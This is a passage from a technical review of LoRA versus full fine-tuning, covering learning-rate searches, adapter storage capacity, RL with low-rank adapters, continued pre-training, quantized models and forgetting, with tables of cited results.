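The tenfold rule is only a starting point for a learning-rate search. Thinking Machines found preliminary evidence that the ratio is closer to 15 for runs of under about 100 steps, when $B$ is still small. The tenfold ratio also comes from runs with a particular scaling factor.

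### A retuned learning rate closes a gap

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, give an example of how much tuning matters. They trained a 400-million-parameter model to label user prompts as safe or unsafe, using 29,095 examples. The model was an encoder, which reads a whole text at once and here outputs a label instead of generating text. They trained it 15 times with each method, changing the random seed each time. Following the tenfold rule, they used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning.

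The methods counted as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within 2 percentage points of zero. This criterion, set before the runs, is stricter than failing to find a significant difference, which can happen because there are too few runs.

| Accuracy, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Difference (90% interval) | Result |
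|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original learning rates | 82.57% | 84.63% | 2.06 (1.17 to 2.95) | Inconclusive |
| Rates chosen by a search | 84.45% | 84.07% | −0.37 (−0.75 to 0.00) | Equivalent |

The search covered six learning rates for each method, with five seeds per rate, and scored the models on separate validation data. Both methods did best at a quarter of their original rates. At the original rates, full fine-tuning's validation accuracy was only slightly below its best, while LoRA's was over 3 points below. Retuning also cut LoRA's standard deviation between seeds from 1.99 points to 0.65.

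The original LoRA learning rate was probably too high because of the scaling factor. Alderete and colleagues used rsLoRA's formula with α = 64 and rank 16, which gives a factor of 16, while Thinking Machines' settings give a factor of 2 at the same rank. A learning rate that works with a factor of 2 can be far too high with a factor of 16.

The two best rates were again ten times apart, but this only weakly supports the rule. The search used the same multiples of two rates that were already ten times apart, and accuracy hardly changed among the lower rates. The equivalence also applies only to one small model and one classification task.

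### LoRA forgets least in nine of twelve settings

Methods that reach similar accuracy on the new task can differ in how much else they make the model forget. Li and colleagues measured accuracy and forgetting for LoRA, DoRA, PiSSA, MiLoRA, OFT and HRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples of mathematics or code, with adapters on all seven matrices in each layer and about the same number of trained parameters for every method. They ran each combination with three seeds and five learning rates, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, and chose the rate that did best on held-out examples of the new task. They measured forgetting as the rise in next-token loss on 200 Wikipedia articles.

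These are the results for Llama after training on code. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are programming tests:

| Method | Learning rate | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | | 31.7% | 50.8% | 0 |
| LoRA | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 37.0% | 54.8% | 0.011 |
| DoRA | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 37.8% | 56.1% | 0.014 |
| HRA | 10⁻³ | 35.6% | 55.6% | 0.015 |
| MiLoRA | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 37.8% | 54.1% | 0.023 |
| OFT | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 39.0% | 54.4% | 0.025 |
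| PiSSA | 10⁻⁴ | 40.4% | 53.9% | 0.043 |

A rise of 0.011 means the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. PiSSA forgot four times as much as LoRA, but it gained the most on HumanEval+.

LoRA caused the least forgetting in both coding settings and in four of the six mathematics settings (two models at three adapter sizes each). Li and colleagues also trained an image generator to draw a particular cat and measured how much its pictures of unrelated subjects changed. LoRA changed them least at three of four adapter sizes, so it caused the least forgetting in nine of the twelve settings overall. DoRA had a higher average task score than LoRA in 10 of 14 comparisons, usually with slightly more forgetting.

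One of the exceptions shows how strongly the learning rate can affect forgetting. For Qwen on mathematics, the search selected a rate of 10⁻³ for LoRA at rank 7 and 10⁻⁵ at rank 14. Test accuracy was almost the same, at 83.1% and 83.2%, but forgetting was 0.0237 at the higher rate and 0.0020 at the lower one. The smaller rank is unlikely to have caused the extra forgetting, because forgetting rose with rank for Llama, where the selected rate was the same at every rank. When several rates give nearly the same accuracy, the selection can depend on chance, and forgetting can then differ by a factor of ten.

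When Li and colleagues chose the learning rate using two seeds and measured forgetting on the third, LoRA still forgot least in eight of the twelve settings. They didn't test full fine-tuning, which also forgets less at lower learning rates, so their results only rank LoRA against other parameter-efficient methods.

### Restoring parts of the original weights

Li and colleagues then edited the trained models to find out which changes mattered. They first restored the original singular values while keeping the new directions $u_i$ and $v_i$. At the largest adapter sizes, this changed task scores by at most one percentage point, so what the models had learned was mostly in the directions.

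The other methods also nearly preserve the singular values, which undermines one argument for OFT, that fine-tuning should preserve them. In the Llama models, the shift in singular values was 3% to 4% as large as the whole weight change for LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA, and about 11% for MiLoRA. A small random change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would give about 1/√4,096, or 1.6%, so simple geometry explains most of why these shifts are small. Neither OFT nor HRA had a consistent advantage in accuracy or forgetting.

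Next, they sorted the pieces of each matrix by their original singular values and restored the original directions in the top, middle or bottom group. Restoring the top group reduced average forgetting most for all six methods, sometimes even when it was a smaller edit than the alternatives. But it could also destroy performance on the new task. This table shows the effect on the mathematics models with the largest adapters:

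| Top group restored | Qwen accuracy (points) | Qwen forgetting | Llama accuracy (points) | Llama forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | −1.0 | −0.003 | −27.4 | −0.025 |
| DoRA | −0.2 | −0.003 | −27.0 | −0.023 |
| OFT | +1.0 | −0.007 | −19.0 | −0.034 |
| MiLoRA | 0.0 | −0.004 | −5.8 | −0.049 |
| HRA | −77.6 | −0.003 | −11.1 | −0.089 |
| PiSSA | −87.3 | −0.011 | −71.2 | −0.063 |

For LoRA on Llama, the edit removed about half the forgetting but lowered accuracy by 27 points. The largest losses probably include both lost learning and damage from combining old and new directions that no longer fit together. The results link forgetting to changes in the largest components but don't provide a general way to undo it.

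### What a fair comparison needs

Few papers document the controls needed for a reliable comparison. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers behind methods in Hugging Face's library. Nearly all used the same starting model and data for the two methods being compared in at least one main comparison, but only nine reported training both methods repeatedly and measuring the variation between runs. Seven reported using validation data to choose each method's learning rate from at least three values. Most of the other papers were unclear, so some researchers may have used these controls without reporting them. Lee and colleagues separately reviewed 64 LoRA papers and found that 46 gave results at a fixed learning rate.

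A fair comparison needs the same model, data, batch size, number of steps and format for the training answers. In another experiment, Alderete and colleagues trained a text-generating model to give only a verdict, and it was 2.65 points less accurate with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. When they trained it to add a one-sentence reason after the verdict, the two methods were equally accurate. They hadn't tuned the learning rates for this model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

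The methods should also train the same layers, so a comparison with full fine-tuning should apply LoRA to the MLP layers as well as the attention layers. The rank has to be high enough for the dataset, because LoRA learns more slowly once the data exceed the adapter's capacity.

Each method needs its own learning-rate search, scored on data that the final test doesn't use. If the best rate is at the edge of the range, the search should go further. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, HRA did best on Llama at the highest rate they tried. Tripling that rate later raised its accuracy at the smallest size from 67.6% to 70.2%, but also raised forgetting from 0.034 to 0.055. Running each method with several seeds at its chosen rate then shows whether a difference between methods is larger than the variation between runs.

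Comparisons of side effects also have to account for how well each model learned the new task. A method can appear to forget less, or to preserve refusals better, only because it learned less. One solution is to report the side effect at every learning rate and compare models with similar task scores. Li and colleagues did this for mathematics by plotting accuracy against forgetting for every combination of learning rate and adapter size. For each PiSSA model, a model trained with another method did at least as well on both measures and better on at least one. LoRA and DoRA models were repeatedly among those that no other model beat in this way, as were OFT models on Llama.

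## How much each method can learn

A LoRA adapter can store only a limited amount of information. LoRA learns about as fast as full fine-tuning until the data exceed this limit, provided that every layer is adapted and the learning rate is well chosen. Most fine-tuning datasets fit within the limit, and reinforcement learning needs far less capacity than they do. Continued pre-training on billions of tokens needs more capacity than an ordinary adapter has.

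### Low ranks fall behind as the data grow

Thinking Machines looked for the limit by training Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. They made one pass over Tulu3, an instruction-following dataset, and one over part of OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. For each setting, they tried a range of learning rates and plotted the lowest loss any of them reached at each step.

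The loss followed nearly the same curve in full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA, falling by about the same amount each time the number of steps doubled. Lower-rank LoRA also followed this curve at first, but then its loss fell more slowly, and this slowdown came earliest at the lowest ranks. An adapter that runs out of capacity therefore needs more data for the same improvement.

High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning didn't match exactly. On a 1B model, high-rank LoRA did better on one dataset and worse on the other, which Thinking Machines said might be due to random variation.

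### Ten million tokens in an adapter

A rough estimate of the limit compares the bits in the data with the bits an adapter can store. If a model gives the next token a probability of 1/2, a compression program using the model's predictions needs one bit to record that token. At a probability of 1/8, it needs three. The total loss over the first pass through a dataset, converted to bits, is therefore an upper bound on what a model must store to memorise the dataset. Thinking Machines put this bound at around 1 bit per token for typical text. They assume an adapter can store 2 bits per parameter, a figure from earlier experiments with synthetic facts.

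Each unit of rank adds 2.62 million parameters to an adapter on all seven matrices in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Ten million tokens then need a rank of at least

$$r = \frac{10^7 \text{ tokens} \times 1 \text{ bit}}{2.62 \times 10^6 \text{ parameters} \times 2 \text{ bits}} \approx 1.9$$

| Rank | Adapter parameters | Capacity at 2 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 million | 5.2 million bits |
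| 4 | 10.5 million | 21 million bits |
| 16 | 41.9 million | 84 million bits |
| 256 | 671 million | 1.34 billion bits |

Ten million tokens are about twice what a rank-1 adapter can hold, but they fill only an eighth of a rank-16 adapter.

This calculation overestimates the capacity needed because it counts the bits required to memorise every token. Fine-tuning is usually meant to teach patterns that carry over to new text, and these take fewer bits to store than the examples themselves. Pre-training is an extreme case: Llama-3.1-8B learned from 15 trillion tokens, although it can store only 16 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. Thinking Machines regard how much capacity useful learning needs as an open question.

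In a replication by Baseten (2025), a company that sells model hosting, LoRA at ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples of writing clinical notes, while rank 8 and above kept up. The examples had about 1,000 output tokens each, or 30 million in total, which by the same estimate would need about rank 6 on an 8B model. This agreement is only suggestive, because the estimate depends on the size of the model and on how predictable the notes are.

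### Measuring bits per parameter

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured storage directly by training adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and general knowledge doesn't help predict it. If the trained model can encode a sequence in 500 bits, it must have stored 204 bits about that sequence. The researchers increased the number of sequences until the total stored stopped growing.

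These are their results for a model with 2.2 million parameters after 256,000 steps:

| What they trained | Trained parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on MLP only, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on attention only, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |

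Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and the amount was still rising when training stopped. The assumed 2 bits per parameter is so far reasonable, though the experiment included no model as large as 8B. Filling an adapter also takes a long time. After 16,000 steps, the adapters and the full model held 14% to 34% less than after 256,000, and many fine-tuning runs last only hundreds of steps. A short run could fall behind before it nears the adapter's storage limit.

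Pre-training did not increase how much an adapter could store. An adapter on a randomly initialised model at first stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the frozen output layer couldn't give any token a probability above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues added one trained number that rescaled the output scores, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, compared with 2.96 on a pre-trained model with the same addition. Pre-training provides knowledge that an adapter can build on, but that knowledge doesn't help it memorise random tokens.

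Adapters show a similar limit when they learn real facts. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that higher-rank adapters memorised more new knowledge, and that an adapter of fixed rank failed once the amount of knowledge grew too large. Lower-rank adapters stored more per parameter, whereas Tan and colleagues found the reverse with random tokens. The two studies measure capacity differently. The first uses the most text an adapter can take before its test score drops below a threshold, while Tan and colleagues count bits.

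An adapter can also reproduce a text without storing every bit of it. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, point out that under greedy decoding a model repeats a passage exactly if it gives every correct token a probability above 0.5, because no other token can then be more likely. This can happen while the model's loss is still close to 1 bit per token.

### Attention adapters learn less at the same size

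Adapting only the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues originally did, is a poor choice for learning. On Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines compared an attention-only adapter of rank 256 (0.25 billion parameters) with an MLP-only adapter of rank 128 (0.24 billion). The MLP adapter reached a clearly lower loss, and adding attention adapters to it brought no further gain. Thinking Machines found the same pattern in a mixture-of-experts model, on a small reasoning dataset and in RL on mathematics problems.

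Attention-only LoRA also learned more slowly on small datasets, so limited capacity can't be the whole explanation. Thinking Machines suggests a further explanation based on gradients. A small training step on one token changes the prediction of another in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. This dot product is a sum over all the trained weights, so the layers with the most weights usually contribute most. In Llama-3.1-8B, about four-fifths of the weights in each transformer block's matrices belong to the MLP, so an adapter that leaves out the MLP imitates full fine-tuning poorly from the first steps.

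MLP adapters also stored more than attention adapters in the random-token experiments. In the 2.2-million-parameter model, they stored 51% more at nearly the same adapter size. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they stored over four times as much, although the attention adapters were sensitive to the learning rate in that model, so better settings might narrow the gap. Tan and colleagues suggest that an MLP adapter has more direct control over a prediction. It changes the vector at the current position, while an attention adapter works through averages over earlier positions.

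Where the parameters are placed can also matter within a single kind of adapter. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) describes giving higher ranks to layers with larger gradients, which helps in SFT. In RL on school mathematics with Qwen2.5-1.5B, this lowered accuracy by 4.5 points compared with a uniform rank using the same total number of parameters.

### A penalty at large batch sizes

LoRA can also fall behind full fine-tuning when batches are large, even if it has enough capacity. When Thinking Machines trained models on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA's loss rose faster than full fine-tuning's as the batch size increased. At a batch size of 32, the gap between the two methods was small and shrank during training. At large batch sizes it persisted, and raising the rank didn't help. They think the cause is that training a product of two matrices works less well than training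 one matrix directly. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so the problem mainly affects developers who use large batches to train faster across many GPUs.

### Why RL needs so little capacity

In the common form of RL, the training step for an answer $o$ to a question $q$ follows

$$s \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$$

where $s$ is the answer's score after subtracting the average for that question. The gradient depends on the model and on the answer it happened to write, but not on whether the answer is right. Only $s$ carries that information. If the score just marks an answer right or wrong, each answer provides about one bit, however many thousands of tokens it contains. In SFT, by contrast, every token of a written example provides information.

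Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 problems from the MATH benchmark with 32 answers to each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. By their count, a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits. By the same reasoning, they predict that LoRA could reproduce the results of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with RL directly from a base model, using 5.3 million answers.

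Their experiments supported the argument. On GSM8K and MATH, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of RL, and did well over a wider range of learning rates. They used the Llama base model for these tests because Qwen's pre-training data had already improved its mathematics. On DeepMath, a larger and harder dataset, Qwen3-8B improved almost identically with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at different ranks. With both methods, the model began to write longer answers in which it checked its work and backtracked.

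This family of algorithms can extract at most one bit per answer, though other forms of RL could extract more. A model that never gets an answer right learns nothing, because all its scores are equal.

### Thirteen trained parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went far below rank 1. Their method, TinyLoRA, computes the change to each weight matrix from a few trained numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$:

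$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^T$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the largest components of $W$, usually the top two, and each $P_i$ is a small fixed random matrix. If all the matrices in the model share the same $v$, the whole adapter can be just a few numbers. The experiments used seven learning rates at each size, with results averaged over three seeds.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K | RL | SFT |
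|---|---|---|
| No training | 76% | 76% |
| 13 parameters | 91% | 83% |
| 120 parameters | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits. The RL run sampled about 90,000 answers, so the model needed only about 0.2% of the one-bit-per-answer limit. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Part of the rise from 76% could also come from learning the expected answer format, since another team's evaluation, which they cite, puts the same model at 88.2% on GSM8K before the RL run.

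On harder problems, training only a few parameters fell further short of full fine-tuning. The model averaged 40.3% on six benchmarks before training on difficult MATH problems, 50.1% after training 13 parameters, 53.2% after training 196 and 55.2% after full fine-tuning. The mathematics-specialised version reached 55.0% with 100,000 trained parameters and 59.5% with full fine-tuning. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same result, possibly because Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems. All these tests were in mathematics.

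### What RL cannot put into an adapter

The small amount of information in a score also limits what RL can teach. Tan and colleagues trained the same rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with SFT and with GRPO, a widely used RL method. The training data included secret records, such as a user's two-digit code, which the model could answer only by remembering them. SFT stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of that in eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none. With GRPO, the model sampled 1,536 answers for a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the data, and between 0 and 10 were correct, so it was rarely rewarded for the right code.

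GRPO stores some details of its training data when the model already produces the right answers. On three-digit addition, the model was right 77% of the time before this training, and SFT and GRPO brought it to about the same accuracy. Compared with control models trained on other sums, SFT stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples and GRPO about 57. An adapter too small to memorise a dataset can therefore still be large enough for RL, though mostly for strengthening what the model could already do.

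### Replications and a collapse at high rank

Several groups have repeated parts of this work. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3-3B on mathematics for 500 steps, and its average reward followed the same curve with rank-1 LoRA as with full fine-tuning. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* reports matching results for SFT and RL on small datasets with Qwen3-4B. A survey, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), describes an earlier experiment in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning in RLHF on LLaMA-7B. *SRPO* (2026) reports that rank-128 LoRA reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, though its training method also gives feedback on individual tokens. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to raise a 1.5B model to 43.3% on the same competition for only $9.

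*RL Learning with LoRA*, a partial replication by the blogger kalomaze, was less favourable to very low ranks. Rank 1 was enough to teach Qwen3-4B to sort names, although full fine-tuning stayed slightly ahead. When the task was to reorder shuffled sentences, ranks 1 and 4 improved more slowly than ranks 16 and 64 over 100 steps, and the differences were larger on long mathematics problems. But all the runs used rsLoRA's scaling with the same α. With Adam, this makes a rank-64 adapter change the output about eight times as much in its first steps as a rank-1 adapter. The low ranks may have learned more slowly because their steps were too small, and rank 1 was still improving when the sentence-ordering run ended.

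Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found the opposite problem. They trained the base version of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the hardest DeepMath problems, using the same learning rate for every rank:

| LoRA rank | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 78.1% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Full fine-tuning scored 77.3% with the same random seed and averaged 73.2% over three seeds. The results at low ranks support the claim that RL needs little capacity. The collapse at high ranks can't be due to a lack of capacity, so it must be due to unstable training. Thinking Machines saw no collapse with the same base model when they chose the learning rate separately for each rank. Kazakov and Javat accept that separate tuning could change the rank at which training collapses.

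Larger batches didn't stop the high ranks from failing. At a batch size of 128, rank 64 failed as well, scoring 8.7% with one seed and 8.6% with another. Each run made one pass over the data, so doubling the batch size also halved the number of steps, and even rank 8's score fell from 78.1% to 64.0%.

Kazakov and Javat also found that full fine-tuning did better in RL on logic puzzles, scoring 19.1% compared with 16.6% for DoRA and 11.8% for rank-8 LoRA. However, they ran each method only once and did not search for the best learning rate for each, and full fine-tuning's scores on DeepMath had varied by several points between seeds. It is therefore unclear whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning in RL outside mathematics.

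### Continued pre-training favours full fine-tuning

The clearest advantage for full fine-tuning comes from datasets of billions of tokens. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. They adapted all the attention and MLP matrices and searched for good learning rates for both methods. These are the best scores on HumanEval, a programming test, and GSM8K:

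| Continued pre-training | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, HumanEval | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematics, GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |

Full fine-tuning reached 21.8% with only 4 billion tokens of code, nearly matching LoRA's result with 20 billion. The capacity estimate predicts a gap like this because a rank-256 adapter on this model has about 640 million parameters and can hold 1.3 billion bits, while 20 billion tokens contain roughly 16 times as much information. The paper also reports less forgetting with LoRA, but that result depends on the data.

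Biderman and colleagues also measured the rank needed to closely approximate the change that full fine-tuning made to the weights. After 250 million tokens of code, it was already 10 to 100 times higher than the rank people usually choose for LoRA. This doesn't prove that the task requires such a high rank, because a different, low-rank change might have worked equally well.

With smaller instruction datasets, high-rank LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning. After training on 73 million tokens of coding questions and answers, LoRA at rank 256 scored 49.8% on HumanEval and full fine-tuning scored 49.7%. After training on 103 million tokens of mathematics, LoRA at the same rank scored 63.4% on GSM8K and full fine-tuning scored 64.2%.

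Rank 16 scored only 35.8% on code after four passes, which the capacity estimate doesn't explain. The adapter could hold about 80 million bits, enough for 73 million tokens at 1 bit each. One possible cause is the learning rate. Biderman and colleagues kept the scaling factor at 2 for every rank, so the best learning rate should be about four times higher at rank 16 than at rank 256. If they didn't tune the rate for each rank, rank 16 was at a disadvantage. The run may also have been too short to use the adapter's full capacity. A low-rank adapter may therefore learn less than a high-rank one even when its estimated capacity is large enough for the data.

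Broader comparisons disagree about how often this matters. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Within or Beyond?*, tested parameter-efficient methods on 20 datasets and 11 sets of deliberately difficult inputs. The methods did well on standard tasks but showed weaknesses on complex and adversarial ones. Liu and colleagues also prove that full fine-tuning can reach every model that a parameter-efficient method can, and more. The proof covers only which models each method can reach, so training may still find a better one with LoRA. Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *How Much is Too Much?*, found LoRA competitive with full fine-tuning and sometimes better, particularly on reasoning tasks at certain ranks.

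### Pre-training with low-rank updates

A single low-rank correction is too small for pre-training, but a series of them can add up to a high-rank change. ReLoRA, a method from 2023, repeatedly trains an adapter, merges it into the weights and starts a new one. Ten adapters of rank 128 can together produce a change of rank 1,280. ReLoRA begins with ordinary full training, so it doesn't train a model from scratch with low-rank updates alone.

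GaLore, from 2024, trains all the weights without an adapter. It compresses each gradient matrix $G$ to a smaller matrix $P^TG$, runs Adam on the smaller matrix and expands the result to update the full weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix compressed to rank 128, Adam's running averages take up 1/32 of their usual space. GaLore recomputes $P$ at intervals, so successive updates can point in different directions and the total change can have a high rank. Both methods are meant to save memory during pre-training without limiting the model to what one small adapter can learn.

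### Repairing quantized models

Full fine-tuning may also have an advantage when developers train a model to work with rounded weights. In *QATFactory*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3.5-9B to NVFP4, a 4-bit format that modern GPUs can compute with directly. They simulated the rounding during training and taught the model to match the original model's token probabilities. When they used LoRA, they added the adapter to the weights before rounding, which avoids QLoRA's merging problem.

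| Qwen3.5-9B | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 71.7% |
| Rounded without training | 65.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 68.9% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 68.0% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 67.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 67.9% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 67.6% |

LoRA cut memory use from 167 GiB to 57 GiB at rank 16, but raising the rank didn't close the gap, so a shortage of parameters seems an unlikely cause. A low-rank matrix cancels rounding errors poorly, which could explain some of the difference.

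The evidence for a general gap is weaker than the averages suggest, because most of the difference comes from one programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench, where full fine-tuning scored 83.0% and the LoRA models scored between 70.0% and 75.7%. On the other seven benchmarks, full fine-tuning averaged 66.9%, about the same as LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 and slightly below the 67.7% for LoRA at rank 4. Full fine-tuning did match the original model's probabilities more closely on average. Xu and colleagues give a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for their distillation runs in general. If they also used it for the LoRA runs on this model, it was probably far too low, and tuning LoRA's learning rate separately might have narrowed the gap.

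## What each method makes a model forget

LoRA's limited capacity could also be an advantage, because changing less of the model might preserve more of its old abilities. In early comparisons, which used the learning rates that gave the best scores on the new task, models trained with LoRA usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned models. Later experiments found that full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate can cause as little forgetting as LoRA, or even less. LoRA can also cause more forgetting than full fine-tuning, for example when a developer merges several adapters into the same model one after another.

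### LoRA learns less and forgets less

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics and measured what it forgot by averaging its accuracy on three multiple-choice tests unrelated to the training data. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In WinoGrande, it picks what a pronoun refers to. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. Guessing would average about 33%.

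| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pre-training | 54.5% | 61.7% (rank 256) |
| Code, questions and answers | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, continued pre-training | 61.3% | 61.6% (rank 256) |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 55.9% | 56.7% (rank 256) |

Training on code made models forget much less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but the two methods were almost equal after training on mathematics. The mathematical web pages are largely ordinary English, which may be why training on them caused the least forgetting. Models tended to forget more the longer they were trained, and those trained with LoRA forgot more at higher ranks.

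A model that learns little also tends to forget little, so "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" (Biderman et al.) plots performance on the new skill against performance on old ones. When trained on coding questions, rank-256 LoRA matched full fine-tuning's HumanEval score and forgot less. When trained on mathematics questions, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off. In continued pre-training on mathematics, full fine-tuning's GSM8K score rose far above LoRA's without any extra forgetting. The paper concludes that LoRA can offer a better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics, which is a more modest claim than its title suggests.

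LoRA also preserved more variety in the model's answers than full fine-tuning did. Biderman and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to each HumanEval problem and counted how many were different. The base model produced the most distinct solutions, the fully fine-tuned model produced the fewest, and the LoRA model was in between. This was true of both correct and incorrect solutions. The measure is crude because two programs that differ only in formatting count as different.

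They also tried two standard ways of restraining full fine-tuning, and neither reduced forgetting. One was attention dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the attention computation during training. The other was weight decay, whose failure is less surprising because it pulls weights towards zero, not towards their pre-trained values.

### Full fine-tuning at lower learning rates

Biderman and colleagues varied the length of training but used only the best learning rate for each method. Liu and colleagues included every learning rate from their search and checkpoints saved during training. They pre-trained the smallest GPT-2 model themselves, then fine-tuned it on mathematics, everyday instructions or code. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the pre-training text.

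When full fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pre-training, they found that for every LoRA checkpoint, there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that forgot less and had learned at least as much. This could be a different full fine-tuning checkpoint for each LoRA checkpoint. Higher LoRA ranks generally had better trade-offs between learning and forgetting than lower ones. The result was the same for Llama-2-7B after one pass over a set of mathematics questions.

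These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Suppose LoRA gains 20 points on a new task and loses 2 on old ones, while full fine-tuning gains 22 and loses 6, so that LoRA learns less and forgets less. Full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate might gain 20.5 points and lose 1.5, beating LoRA on both measures, but a researcher who reports only the run with the highest new-task score would miss this. When Liu and colleagues kept only the learning rate at which each method scored highest on the new task, they reproduced the pattern that Biderman and colleagues had found.

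The evidence against LoRA is weaker for code. Liu and colleagues' 7B experiment covered only mathematics, where the earlier curves already favoured full fine-tuning. They tested code only on GPT-2, so neither study included a full learning-rate comparison for a 7B model trained on code, the case that had looked best for LoRA.

### Why smaller steps do less damage

Liu and colleagues use an approximation that helps to explain why the learning rate matters. At the end of pre-training, the slope of the pre-training loss is close to zero, so a small change to the weights, $\Delta\theta$, raises that loss by about

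$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{T} H\,\Delta\theta$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For a single weight with curvature $h$, a change of $d$ raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}hd^2$. Doubling the change therefore quadruples the damage. Direction matters as well: a change of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but by only 0.005 if the curvature is 1.

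A lower learning rate might thus reduce forgetting merely because the model's weights change less and it learns less. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, ruled out learning less as the reason by comparing models at the same training loss. They fine-tuned four 1B models on assistant conversations at several learning rates. At the same loss, models trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability.

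The reason seems to be that large steps change the model more for the same reduction in loss. Rofin and colleagues measured how far the model's internal vectors rotated away from those of the base model. Along each step, the rotation grew in proportion to the distance moved, while the loss fell by less and less. Suppose a short step lowers the loss by 0.10 and causes 1 degree of rotation, and a step twice as long lowers the loss by 0.15 and causes 2 degrees. To lower the loss by 0.30, the model needs either three short steps, which cause 3 degrees of rotation in total, or two long steps, which take less time but cause 4 degrees.

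Pre-training can also make a model more fragile. Earlier work found that longer pre-training sometimes led to a worse model after fine-tuning, even though the base model was better. Rofin and colleagues attribute this to the falling learning rate near the end of pre-training. The lower rate lets the model settle where the loss curves more sharply, so a fine-tuning step of a given size does more damage.

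*Forgetting in Language Models* reports a similar effect of the learning rate in tiny models. The 2026 paper describes pre-training 6-million-parameter models on English and fine-tuning them on Spanish until they all reached the same loss. Lower fine-tuning rates and higher pre-training rates both preserved more English, but each further cut to the fine-tuning rate helped less.

Two papers disagree about how much a low learning rate hurts performance on the new task. Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that smaller rates did less damage to general capabilities while new-task scores stayed comparable. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that the fixed small rate Lin and colleagues recommend severely hurt new-task performance. A difference in training length could explain the disagreement, because a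 low rate needs more steps to learn the same amount. The second paper proposes a compromise called FINCH, which lowers the rate for batches with a high loss, where the risk of forgetting is greater, and raises it as the model fits the new data better.

### A model can't forget what it never learned

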